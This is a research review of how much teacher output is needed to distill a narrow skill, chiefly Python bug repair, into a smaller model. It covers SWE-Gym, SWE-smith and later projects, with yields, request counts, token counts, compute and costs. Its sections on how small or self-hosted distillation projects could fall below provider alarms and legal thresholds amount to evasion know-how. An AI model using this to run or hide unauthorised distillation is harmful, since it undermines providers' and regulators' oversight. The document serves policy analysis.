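# Distilling a single skill from one AI model into another, and how much data it takes

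## What distilling a single skill means, and how its volume is counted

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, which is usually the stronger of the two. AI companies routinely distill their own large models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. A competitor can also distill any model that answers its requests. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes both uses and accuses three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude through fraudulent accounts.

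A developer may want only one of the teacher's skills, such as repairing software, solving mathematics problems or finding security flaws. The amount of output needed to copy a skill matters for policy because several laws and company alarms apply only above a set amount of computing work, requests or tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes text). If a dangerous skill can be copied from very little output, a developer could do so without reaching any of those thresholds.

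### One repaired bug as training data

Large language models learn in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of general text, which usually takes most of the computing. Fine-tuning then trains it to imitate a much smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a test or a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Distillation is mostly fine-tuning, but a teacher model can also supply the scores for reinforcement learning. Anthropic reports that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for this purpose.

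*A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows one software repair. The teacher has to make a program work with a new release of an outside library. It runs the program's tests and traces the failure to a function that the new release removed. It then swaps in the apparent replacement everywhere the old function was used. A targeted test passes, but the full set of tests shows that the change broke something else, so the teacher undoes it. It writes a small wrapper around the new function and leaves the rest of the code alone, and all the tests pass.

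A trajectory is the full record of such a run, including each thought, action and result. The model works through a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and prompts and runs it step by step as an agent. In OpenHands, a common scaffold, the tools are a command line and a file editor. In each turn, the model proposes an action, and the scaffold carries it out and sends back the result.

A developer could take the final answer, the written-out reasoning or the full trajectory from this run. The final answer here is the finished patch. Distillation on answers alone omits the intermediate reasoning, and *Position* (2026), a paper on where companies should use language models, discusses the limits of this method, especially for small student models. Written-out reasoning adds an explanation of why the missing function caused the failure and why a wrapper is safer than a wholesale swap. For a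 mathematics problem, where the model needs nothing from outside, the question, reasoning and answer make up the whole record. For software, only the trajectory includes the commands, the test output, the bad patch and its reversal. Luo and colleagues point out that the patch itself is useless in another repository. The procedure of reproducing the failure, keeping edits local, running the full tests and rolling back when something breaks does carry over.

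The training step is the same for all three. The student reads the task and the record up to some point and assigns a probability to every possible next token. For a task q and a teacher's text y₁ … y_T, the quantity that training reduces is

−Σ log P(yₜ | q, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

which is small when the student finds the teacher's choices likely. With trajectories, the developer usually leaves tool results out of the sum and gives them to the student only as context, so that it learns to choose commands and does not learn to make up test output. A developer with access to the teacher's own probabilities can match those directly, which *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection* (2026) calls white-box distillation. Where only the text is available, the usual procedure, as *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) sets it out, is to sample several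 answers to each problem, filter them and fine-tune on what remains.

A student learns hardly any Python from a single repair, because pretraining and earlier fine-tuning have already taught it to read code, use common libraries and follow instructions. The trajectories mainly show it how to apply that knowledge over many turns. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three sizes of the same open-weight coding model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run) on the same 491 trajectories. On a benchmark of 500 real software issues, the smallest student then solved 10.6% and the largest 20.6%, where none had solved more than 7% before. The amount of data a skill needs therefore depends on the student. This is true even with a very strong teacher, since smaller models struggle to learn from complex records produced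 by much stronger ones, according to work cited in *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation*.

### From kept runs to requests, tokens and compute

Papers tend to report the size of the finished dataset. The teacher produced more than that, because many attempts fail. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the simplest method for agents, the developer runs a model on many tasks, keeps only the successful runs and trains on those. The share of attempted runs that succeed and can serve as training data is the yield, and it links the dataset to the work behind it:

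- attempts = kept runs ÷ yield
- exchanges = attempts × turns per run
- generation compute = tokens × FLOP per token

An exchange is one request to a model and its reply, so an agent run of 20 turns is about 20 exchanges. Engineers measure computing work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions and multiplications. Generation compute includes the work done on failed attempts.

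The share of runs that succeed can be low. Pan and colleagues recorded 6,048 runs, of which 491, or 8%, passed the tests. The failed runs averaged about 17,200 tokens, nearly as many as the 18,600 for successful ones. The success rate depends heavily on the teacher. On the same 230 tasks, with the same limit of 50 turns, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 67 times and GPT-4o 19 times. At those rates, a developer who wanted 500 successful runs would need about 1,700 attempts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or about 6,100 with GPT-4o. Both models date from 2024. A current one would presumably fail less often on the same tasks, so the number of requests needed for a dataset of a given size should fall as teachers improve.

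The yield also depends on what counts as success. A program can sort the runs when the task is software with tests or a mathematics problem with a known answer, as many have. A stricter filter lowers the yield and can make the data worse. The repair described above includes a bad patch, so a developer who kept only runs without missteps would discard the whole run, and the student would not see how the teacher noticed the error and recovered. Luo and colleagues raise this objection to keeping only clean successes. A student working alone also makes its own early mistakes and ends up in situations that no teacher run contains. One remedy is to have the teacher comment on the student's attempts, but then the number of exchanges depends on how often the student tries, so the formula for exchanges no longer applies without changes.

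As a rule of thumb, a model uses two FLOP per active parameter per token, because each parameter in use contributes one multiplication and one addition (Epoch AI, *Is a compute crunch coming?*, 2026). Many large models are mixtures of experts, which activate only some of their parameters because they send each token through only a few of their parallel blocks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral, an open-weight model with 47 billion parameters, of which about 13 billion are active for any one token, so each token takes roughly 26 billion FLOP. Companies seldom publish these figures for their best models. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* estimates, on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that GPT-4o has 100 billion active parameters and so uses 200 billion FLOP per token.

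The rule leaves out attention, the operation by which a model relates each token to the ones before it, which takes more computation as the text gets longer. Agents work with long texts, and Epoch AI represents their requests as 25,000 or 128,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output. It estimates that the same stock of chips could produce about 20 billion output tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of input per request, but only 500 million with 128,000. The rule is therefore adequate for short agent runs but gives too low a figure for long ones.

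### Why the counts do not convert into one another

Suppose three developers each send 100,000 requests to the same teacher, which has 100 billion active parameters. One wants a bug-fixing agent, one wants worked mathematics solutions, and one wants short answers to general questions. The numbers are invented, but the agent's are close to what Pan and colleagues saw.

| | Bug-fixing agent | Worked mathematics | Short answers |
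|---|---|---|---|
| Turns per attempt | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Attempts | 5,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Yield | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| Kept records | 500 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Tokens per attempt | 20,000 | 10,000 | 500 |
| Total tokens | 100 million | 1 billion | 50 million |
| Generation compute (FLOP) | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 2 × 10²⁰ | 1 × 10¹⁹ |

An alarm based on the number of requests would treat all three the same. The agent project has 1/200 as many kept records as the collection of short answers, but twice as many tokens.

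Tokens can also be counted in more than one way. The table counts each token of a run once. But the scaffold sends the whole history again at every turn, so if each turn adds 1,000 tokens, the teacher reads or writes 1,000 tokens at the first turn, 2,000 at the second and 20,000 at the last, for a total of 210,000. Counted this way, the agent project comes to 1.05 billion tokens, more than the mathematics project. A provider that caches the earlier computation avoids most of the repeated work but may still count the repeated tokens. A token total from an agent project therefore means little unless its author says whether it includes the repeated input. Here the two counts differ by a factor of about ten.

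Fine-tuning takes less compute than generation. *MoRE* (2026) uses the standard estimate of six FLOP per active parameter per token for training, because the model runs backwards as well as forwards. For a student of 32 billion parameters, five passes over the agent project's 500 kept runs take about 1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Pretraining that student on ten trillion tokens would take about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, some 65,000 times as much as the generation and fine-tuning together. A legal threshold on compute therefore gives very different results depending on whether the student's pretraining counts towards it.

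Public reports of real campaigns mix these units. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges by the three laboratories and attributes 13 million of them to the company MiniMax. MiniMax's total could mean either 13 million single answers or 650,000 agent runs of 20 turns. Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, notes that Google described an attack of 100,000 queries. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) quotes three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, which wrote in September 2026 of "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests".

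### The claim and its three premises

The worry about narrow distillation is an argument with three premises:

1. A narrow skill needs far less generated data than broad capability does.
2. That smaller amount falls below the volume thresholds, meaning the legal duties, treaty limits and provider's alarms that an amount of compute, tokens or requests triggers.
3. The skill the student gains is good enough to matter.

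The evidence on how little data a skill needs comes from experiments in which researchers varied the amount or kept it very small. These cover the software-repair agents of SWE-Gym and its successor SWE-smith, later projects with much larger sets of runs, mathematics learned from about a thousand worked solutions, and tool calling, where it is unclear whether the student learns one skill or many. Evidence on how much data broad capability takes is harder to find. The distillation campaigns against US laboratories don't fill this gap, because Anthropic describes them as aimed at a few areas, chiefly agentic reasoning, tool use and coding. The number of exchanges in these campaigns also doesn't track breadth, since the smallest of the three, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, included reasoning across diverse tasks, while MiniMax's 13 million went to coding and tool use.

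Whether small amounts of data escape notice depends on the thresholds, and the evidence on those comes from the campaigns of 2026 and the compute limits in current and proposed law. It also depends on whether providers look only at volume. Anthropic says it identified campaigns partly by their pattern, such as variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. Some of those signs could show up in a smaller project.

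How good a student must be to matter depends on the skill. A bug-fixing student that solves a fifth of its test problems may be useless as a product. For security work, the comparison is with what attackers can already do, and the evidence comes from Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo, two projects that trained agents on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver finds a hidden string in a deliberately flawed system. Official statements can obscure these differences. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that distillation lets foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). A student can appear to match its teacher on a benchmark and still fall well short on work the benchmark does not cover.

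The premises about data and quality also have to hold for the same project. If an experiment with 500 runs supports the first and one with 50,000 runs supports the second, the two together do not show that anyone can gain a skill that matters from an amount of data too small to notice.

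## Software repair agents trained on a few thousand runs: SWE-Gym and SWE-smith

The SWE-Gym and SWE-smith teams each trained a model to find and fix faults in existing Python programs. Both recorded how many times they ran the teacher as well as how many runs they kept, which gives a fairly complete count of what it took to copy this skill. They trained the same student, the 32-billion-parameter version of the open-weight model Qwen-2.5-Coder, and scored it on the same benchmark, SWE-bench Verified.

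### How SWE-bench scores a repair

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is a set of test problems built from past repairs to 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, someone had reported a fault in the project (an issue), and a developer had later fixed it with a change to the code (a pull request). The model gets the text of the issue and a copy of all the project's code (the repository) from before the fix, and must write its own fix.

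A program then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. One set fails on the old code and passes once the bug is fixed. The other passes both before and after a correct fix, so it catches changes that break something else. The problem counts as solved only if every test passes.

Researchers mostly report scores on two subsets of SWE-bench. SWE-bench Lite has 300 easier problems. SWE-bench Verified has 500, which OpenAI selected in 2024 after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems and removed those with vague descriptions or unfair tests.

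That review missed many bad problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers rechecked 138 of the 500 problems, the ones that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests require details that a correct solution need not have. For example, one issue asks a tool to read Python's type hints, and its tests import a function named `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, so a correct fix that uses a different one fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for extra features that the description leaves out. The faults affect at least 82 of the 500 problems, so a model given only the issue would struggle to score much above 84%.

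OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers to SWE-bench Verified in training. When it had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the problem description for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and told other developers to do the same.

The scores below are therefore useful mainly for comparing students that started from the same model. Any SWE-bench material in Qwen-2.5-Coder's pretraining data would affect its scores both before and after fine-tuning. Both teams also kept the 12 SWE-bench projects out of their main training tasks, so the teacher's runs could not simply pass on the answers. Comparing a student with its teacher is less reliable, since the teacher may have memorised more of the benchmark.

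### SWE-Gym: 491 successful runs

SWE-bench's training set contains only finished patches, with no way to run the code, so Pan and colleagues built SWE-Gym. It has 2,438 tasks from 11 Python projects, and each task includes an issue, a working installation of the software and a set of tests. Getting the old versions of the software to run took about 200 hours of human work.

GPT-4o produced 424 of the 491 successful runs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the other 67, both using OpenHands. The runs averaged about 19 turns each. The team fine-tuned the three student models on them, with at most five passes over the data.

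The table gives the results on SWE-bench Verified before and after training. A run counts as looping if the model takes the same action three times in a row.

| Student's parameters | Problems solved | Runs with looping | Runs with no edit to the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 1.8% → 10.6% | 39.6% → 21.0% | 45.8% → 33.8% |
| 14 billion | 4.0% → 16.4% | 32.1% → 21.3% | 44.9% → 14.5% |
| 32 billion | 7.0% → 20.6% | 29.4% → 23.8% | 9.5% → 13.8% |

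Before training, the two smaller models often got stuck in loops or finished without changing any code, and training made both failures less common. A few hundred examples could plausibly be enough to change working habits like these. This explanation fits the 32-billion-parameter student less well. After training, its rate of looping fell by less than six percentage points and it left the code unchanged slightly more often, yet it solved three times as many problems. It also worked for longer, averaging about 32 turns, up from 25.

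Pan and colleagues also tested the untrained models in Moatless Tools, a scaffold that takes the model through a fixed workflow and leaves it much less to plan. The 32-billion-parameter model solved 19.0% of SWE-bench Lite there, compared with 3.0% in OpenHands, where the model decides for itself what to do next. This suggests that the untrained model struggled partly with planning its own work. After training on the 491 runs, it solved 15.3% in OpenHands.

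The model could already write many of the repairs when something else organised the work, so much of what it learned from the teachers was probably how to organise the work on its own.

The team then tried to improve the student with its own successful runs instead of more runs from the teachers. They had the trained student attempt every SWE-Gym task six times, about 14,600 attempts in all, and collected 868 successes. They mixed these with the 491 teacher runs and fine-tuned the original model again. The mixture had nearly three times as many runs as the teacher set, all of which had passed the tests, but the score on SWE-bench Lite fell from 15.3% to 8.7%.

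Pan and colleagues suggest that a more advanced training method or a stronger base model might have helped. The student's successful runs may also have been the wrong kind of data. In a related test, the team found that repeated attempts succeed mostly on easy tasks, so the 868 runs probably included too few difficult ones. They also contained whatever bad habits the student still had. The result suggests that a run's usefulness depends on how the teacher works as well as on whether the run passes the tests. If so, a developer could not easily replace a few hundred runs from a strong model with thousands of free ones from a weak model, at least with this method.

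Self-training did help a little in Moatless Tools, where there was less to learn. After two rounds of training on their own successful runs, the smallest student rose from 7.0% to 10.0% on SWE-bench Lite, and the largest rose from 19.0% to 19.7%.

More teacher data would have helped. Scores kept rising as the team trained on a quarter, half and all of the runs, most clearly for the largest student. The team stopped at 491 runs because they had no more budget for running the teachers. *SWE-Dev* (2025) later reached 36.6% on SWE-bench Verified with the same base model and scaffold.

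Pan and colleagues also raised the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified without another request to a teacher. They trained a second copy of the model, a verifier, to estimate whether a finished run had succeeded, using runs they already had from the teachers and the student, including failures. The agent then tried each problem up to 16 times and the verifier picked the most promising attempt, which increased the score from 20.6% to 32.0%. The developer has to do the extra computation each time the agent works, and no provider would see it.

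### SWE-smith: breaking working software on purpose

Building SWE-Gym was laborious because each task needed its own old version of the software, and the stored installations took up six terabytes. For *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) instead installed the current version of each of 128 Python projects once and then broke it in hundreds of different ways. An agent did most of the installing, at an average cost of 72 cents per project, and one of the researchers checked its work.

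They used several ways of making bugs, most of which relied on a language model, chiefly OpenAI's o3-mini:

| How the bug arises | Share that broke a test | Usable bugs |
|---|---|---|
| A model inserts a fault into a working function | 56.0% | 17,887 |
| A model rewrites a function from its name and description alone | 35.0% | 4,173 |
| A program makes a random change, such as deleting a loop | 40.2% | 15,641 |
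| A model undoes a past pull request | 33.8% | 2,344 |
| A program merges several bugs that already work | 96.9% | 10,092 |

The team put each candidate bug into the project, ran the tests, and kept the bug only if at least one test that used to pass now failed. About half of 100,000 candidates met this condition, leaving 50,137 tasks. A language model then wrote an issue describing each bug, based on the buggy code, one failing test and the test output. Nobody had to write the problems or solutions by hand, because undoing the bug solves the task.

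Yang and colleagues put the cost of creating the tasks at $1,360 and about 20 hours of one researcher's time. They spent $1,000 on making bugs, $160 on installing the projects and $200 on writing issues for 10,000 of the bugs. At their price of 2.54 cents each, issues for the other 40,000 would cost about $1,000 more. The $1,360 also excludes the teacher's attempts at the tasks, which cost far more than creating the tasks did.

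The teacher was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working in SWE-agent, a scaffold that resembles OpenHands. It made 17,906 attempts at 8,686 tasks, and 6,457 of the attempts (36%) succeeded. The team and Pan et al. had both found that too many repeats of easy tasks make the student worse, so the team kept at most three runs per task, which left 5,016 runs.

Training raised the 32-billion-parameter student's score on SWE-bench Verified from 6.8% to 40.2%. Its teacher scored 58.2% in the same scaffold. The student also beat two older commercial models in that scaffold, GPT-4o (23.0%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (33.6%). Both score much higher in other scaffolds (Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 53.0% in OpenHands), so the student's lead doesn't show that it is the stronger model in general.

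### The first 500 runs and the next 4,500

To compare with SWE-Gym, Yang and colleagues also trained the student on only 500 successful runs, chosen from attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 800 SWE-smith tasks and by GPT-4o on 200. The student reached 28.2%, against 20.6% with SWE-Gym's 491 runs. It also scored 0.7 points higher than a student trained on a similar number of runs from R2E-Gym, another collection of repair tasks.

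The difference from SWE-Gym may not come from the tasks, because most of SWE-Gym's runs came from GPT-4o, most of SWE-smith's came from Claude, and the two teams used different scaffolds.

Going from 500 runs to 5,016 added another 12 points. The first 500 had added about 21, so each later run added roughly a sixteenth as much on average. The larger set also came from a better teacher, so the extra volume alone probably contributed even less. A developer who would settle for about two-thirds of the total gain needed a tenth of the data.

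### Which runs taught the student most

In smaller experiments, Yang and colleagues varied one property of the data at a time. They used the 7-billion-parameter student for most of these, so the scores are low.

SWE-smith first compared four kinds of bug. For each kind, it gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1,000 tasks and trained a student model on 507 of the successful runs. The student trained on undone pull requests scored 9.2%, the one trained on functions rewritten from a description scored 8.8%, and the one trained on random changes made by a program scored 8.6%. The margins of error are nearly two points, so these three are effectively equal. Bugs that a model inserted on purpose led to a score of only 5.7%, and on inspection most of them were simple mistakes, such as two swapped variables. Random changes are the most useful on a tight budget because they cost nothing to make and Claude solved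 745 of the 1,000, against 557 for the undone pull requests.

Training on harder tasks did not clearly improve the students. The teacher solved 58.6% of the tasks that a grading model had rated easy, 41.0% of the medium ones and 17.0% of the hard ones. Yang and colleagues then made four sets of 500 runs with rising average difficulty, and students trained on them scored 12.4%, 10.8%, 13.6% and 12.2%. At the teacher's success rates, the easiest set would take about 950 attempts to collect and the hardest about 2,500. A developer who chose easy tasks could therefore have made less than half as many attempts and ended up with much the same student. The team did not test whether this holds for larger students or larger sets.

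Students trained on issues written by a language model scored about as well as those trained on the original issues written by people (7.7% and 7.8%). In another version, the team replaced the issue with the code of a failing test and its output. The teacher could then see what was wrong, so it skipped writing a small script to reproduce the bug, and the student learned to skip this step too. On the 500 benchmark problems, this student tried to reproduce the bug 127 times, compared with 379 times for a student trained on runs with ordinary issues. Its score was only slightly lower (7.3% against 7.7%), but the drop in reproduction attempts is unusually direct evidence that the student copies the teacher's routine.

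With the number of runs fixed at 700, students did better as the number of projects those runs came from rose from 4 to 25, 50 and 100, though each doubling brought only about the same small gain. Students trained only on successful runs also beat students trained on a random sample of the same size.

The experiment that comes closest to testing whether narrow skills need less data used a single project, the mathematics library SymPy. The team took a version of SymPy from just before January 2022, used a program to create 1,276 bugs in it, and collected 700 successful runs. They tested the students on 22 SWE-bench problems from SymPy from after that date. A small student trained on the 700 SymPy runs solved 21.2%, compared with 13.6% for one trained on 700 runs from 100 projects. A large student that had already learned from the 5,016 runs improved from 33.3% to 42.4% after training on another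 700 from SymPy. Training on SymPy slightly lowered both students' scores on the rest of the benchmark.

The premise predicts this, since the same amount of data helped more on a narrower target. But with 22 problems, the gains amount to two problems or fewer. Yang and colleagues also did not try fewer SymPy runs, so their results don't show whether 100 would have been enough.

### The count in requests and dollars

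Pan and colleagues recorded 6,048 runs, fewer than the 6,716 in their published sampling plan, probably because of technical failures, which they mention for one batch. Failed runs had nearly as many messages as successful ones, so the runs averaged about 19 requests each, or about 115,000 in total. The runs contain 105 million tokens, or more than a billion counting the input repeated across requests.

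Pan and colleagues did not report the total cost of the runs. They note that a frontier model usually costs $1 or more per task of this kind, which would put the total at around $6,000.

For SWE-smith, only upper limits on requests and cost are available. The team stopped each attempt at 75 steps or $2, and each step is one request, so the 17,906 attempts took at most 1.34 million requests and $35,812. The actual figures were probably well below both limits. The kept runs averaged 29 steps. If every success was that long and every failure ran to 75 steps, the total would be about 1.05 million requests. If failures were as short as successes, it would be about 520,000. Nearly all the attempts that were cut off had reached the step limit, so few can have cost the full $2.

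| | SWE-Gym | SWE-smith, 500 runs | SWE-smith, full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 6,048 | 1,000 | 17,906 |
| Successful runs | 491 | 624 | 6,457 |
| Kept for training | 491 | 500 | 5,016 |
| Yield | 8% | 50% | 28% |
| Requests to the teacher | about 115,000 | ceiling: 75,000 | ceiling: 1.34 million |
| Spending on the teacher | roughly $6,000 | ceiling: $2,000 | ceiling: $35,812 |
| Student's score on SWE-bench Verified | 20.6% | 28.2% | 40.2% |

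The middle column shows that SWE-smith trained a better student than SWE-Gym did, from a sixth of the attempts. Part of the reason is that Claude, the stronger teacher, made most of SWE-smith's attempts. That doesn't explain the whole difference, because the same version of GPT-4o solved between 5% and 9% of the tasks in each SWE-Gym batch and 89 of 200, or 45%, in SWE-smith. Many SWE-smith bugs affect only one function, and the tests they break stay in the repository, where the teacher can run them, whereas SWE-bench hides its tests. The scaffold may also have helped.

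Developers who make their own tasks can therefore partly control the yield by making ones the teacher will usually solve. Judging by the evidence about difficulty, the student may lose little. The 500-run experiment needed at most half as many requests as DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude, while the full SWE-smith set probably took several times as many as DeepSeek's.

Making the tasks took at least 60,000 more requests, because the team had models generate about 51,000 candidate bugs and 10,000 issues. Each request was a single question with a short answer, unlike an agent's long run, and could go to a different company's model, as most did here. A developer who needed only 500 runs would need far fewer of these requests, or could download the tasks, which Yang and colleagues published along with the runs.

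The section on compute thresholds covers how the token counts convert into computing work and how the result compares with legal limits.

### Where the copied skill ran out

In more than a quarter of its runs, the student issued the same kind of command at least ten times in a row, usually to page through a file. The teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did this in fewer than 4% of its runs. After ten repetitions, the student failed 89% of the time. More than half of its failures were runs that hit a limit on steps or spending, often before it had found the code it needed to change.

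Yang and colleagues changed the scaffold to warn the student when it repeated itself and, if that failed, to make it choose again. The repetition mostly stopped, but the score fell from 40.2% to 38.4%. They interpret the repetition as a sign that the student cannot solve the problem, not as the cause of its failure. The trained students in SWE-Gym may likewise have looped less partly because they more often had a sensible next step.

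When the student finished by itself, its answer was right 60% of the time, close to the teacher's 63%. It had learned to tell when a repair was done but was weaker at finding the fault.

The student's skill was also confined to Python. The team collected 300 problems in nine other programming languages, including Java, Go and Rust. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 43% of these, while the student solved 8.4%, barely more than the 6.5% solved by the model it started from. In some runs it wrote Python-like code into files in other languages. Its training runs came entirely from Python projects, so it mostly learned to repair Python, and little of the general method carried over. This would be a serious defect for a rival company that wants to sell a coding assistant, but it might not matter to someone who needs one narrow skill.

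The SWE-smith student also scored low on an outside benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), which has harder and longer tasks. It solved 6.8% of the 731 public problems. GPT-4o solved 4.9%, and Qwen-3 32B, a newer open-weight model of the same size, solved 3.4%. GPT-5 solved 25.9% in its strongest setting. The student beat GPT-4o and Qwen-3 32B, which had not learned from the repair runs, by only two to four points, whereas on SWE-bench Verified it had gained more than thirty points over the model it started from. OpenAI, which had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, later audited it for the same kinds of flaws, so these scores need some caution as well. The company also notes that the best score on the public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

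The student models are now old. *Longtail-SWE* (2026) tests models on 202 tasks in 13 programming languages, most of which involve adding new features. Claude Opus 5.5 solves 81.5% at the first attempt. Qwen 3.8, a 27-billion-parameter successor to the students' base model, solves 43.8% at the first attempt and 73.3% if it gets ten. These scores are not directly comparable with SWE-bench scores, but small models clearly start from a higher level now. Both teams began with a student that solved about 7% of the problems and seems mainly to have lacked the habit of working as an agent, much of which it learned from a few hundred runs. A current small model already works as an agent, and what it lacks compared with Opus 5.5 may be harder to copy from 500 examples.

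## What larger sets of software runs add

The SWE-smith student was trained on 5,016 successful runs and still solved 18 percentage points fewer benchmark problems than its teacher. Other teams have trained students on larger sets, in one case more than 71,000 runs, and one team trained the same student on seven different amounts of data. Their results allow a rough estimate of how much extra runs improve a student and how many it would need to match its teacher.

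### Five collections of runs

Pan and colleagues set up SWE-Gym's tasks largely by hand, and later teams handed most of that work to language models. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) took past changes to ten Python projects and had a model write a bug report for each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then produced 3,321 successful runs on these tasks. In *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched six million pull requests to build Scale-SWE, a collection of 100,000 tasks from 5,200 projects. DeepSeek-V3.2 attempted 25,000 of the tasks five times each and succeeded in 71,498 of the 125,000 attempts (57%). The successful runs averaged about 49,000 tokens.

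*daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) built 45,320 tasks from 12,800 projects and kept about 13,000 runs by GLM-4.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) inserted bugs into 77 projects and collected runs by Claude and the open-weight MiniMax 2.5 on about 60,000 of the resulting tasks. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026), a project of the Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit, trained student models on up to 25,000 runs by two earlier Zhipu models.

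Scores from different projects are hard to compare because the scaffold alone can change them by several points. Claude 4.5 Sonnet solves 43.6% of the public SWE-Bench Pro problems in SWE-agent and 52.7% in the scaffold that Wong, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Confucius Code Agent*. Context length, the amount of text the model may work with at once, also matters. The best student from Shen and colleagues scores 49.5% on SWE-bench Verified with a context of 32,000 tokens and 54.2% with 64,000.

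The scores below are all from SWE-bench Verified. For the students, they are the results of imitating the teacher's runs, before any reinforcement learning.

| Project | Student | Teacher | Scaffold | Runs kept | Student's score | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-Coder, 32 billion parameters | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | simplified OpenHands | 3,321 | 7.0% → 34.4% | 53.0% |
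| Shen and colleagues | Qwen 3, 32 billion | GLM-4.5-Air | SWE-agent | 16,000 | 24.4% → 46.6% | 50.5% |
| Fu and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 base model, 32 billion | GLM-4.7 | SWE-agent | about 13,000 | 62.4% after training | 73.8% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen 3, 30 billion (3.3 billion active) | DeepSeek-V3.2 | OpenHands | 71,498 | 22.0% → 64.0% | 73.1% |
| Han and colleagues | Qwen 3, 30 billion (3.3 billion active) | Claude and MiniMax 2.5 | mini-SWE-Agent | from about 60,000 tasks | 59.2% after training | – |

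No two rows in the table share both a student and a scaffold, so the table doesn't show whether 71,498 runs help more than 13,000. Shen and colleagues tested the teacher with the same context limit as the student. The other teachers' scores come from different set-ups, so the gaps between those teachers and their students are approximate.

### One study from start to finish

Shen and colleagues began with three researchers and 32 graphics chips and looked for the cheapest method that worked. They took 121 Python projects from the SWE-smith collection but didn't create any bugs or run any tests. For each function, they picked a type of bug at random from a list of 51 and told the teacher that the function had it, without checking whether it did. The teacher explored the code and changed it, often by tidying or restructuring it.

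The teacher next wrote up its change as if it were a pull request. In a second run, it saw only this description and tried to make the same change again. The team compared the two patches by the share of lines in the first that reappeared in the second:

r = |P₂ ∩ P₁| / |P₁|

where P₁ and P₂ are the sets of changed lines. A value of 1 means that the second run reproduced the whole change.

Shen and colleagues expected to use r as a filter, but it made no clear difference. Students that learned from runs with r = 1 scored about the same as students that learned from unfiltered runs, at every training set size up to 7,400. The largest training sets therefore include failures. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that successful runs taught their small student more than a random sample did. Shen and colleagues suggest that the early gains come from learning to navigate a project and turn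 a request into an edit, which a failed run can also demonstrate. They think correct runs may matter more once a student has those skills, but they could not test this at their scale.

The teacher for most of the experiments was GLM-4.5-Air, which the team ran on its own chips. One pass through every function in the 121 projects produced about 36,000 pairs of runs. The team trained on second runs from these pairs and preferred runs that fit within 32,000 tokens. It cut off the end of longer runs and left out any that would have lost more than about an eighth of their steps.

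The reported cost was 18.7 cents per run in the training set, including the cost of training the student, so the largest GLM-4.5-Air set of 16,000 runs cost $2,987. Buying the teacher's output from Zhipu's paid service would have halved the cost. The student's score rose from 24.4% to 46.6%, about four points below its teacher's.

Shen and colleagues assume an average of 35 requests per run in their cost estimates. Each training run needs two teacher runs, so 16,000 training runs take at least 1.1 million requests, and the whole collection took about 2.5 million. That is far more than the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek. But the teacher was an open-weight model on the team's own machines, so no provider could count the requests. DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax 2.5 are also open-weight, so only the two of the five projects that used Claude had to rely on a company's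 service.

### What each doubling of the data adds

Shen and colleagues trained the same student on seven amounts of data from the same teacher, three times at each size, and tested it in the same scaffold. The table gives the average scores and the gain per doubling of the data since the previous row.

| Runs | Score | Points gained per doubling | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.4% | – | – |
| 400 | 33.5% | – | $75 |
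| 750 | 36.4% | 3.2 | $140 |
| 1,500 | 38.9% | 2.5 | $280 |
| 3,000 | 39.7% | 0.8 | $560 |
| 4,200 | 41.8% | 4.4 | $784 |
| 7,400 | 44.0% | 2.7 | $1,382 |
| 16,000 | 46.6% | 2.3 | $2,987 |

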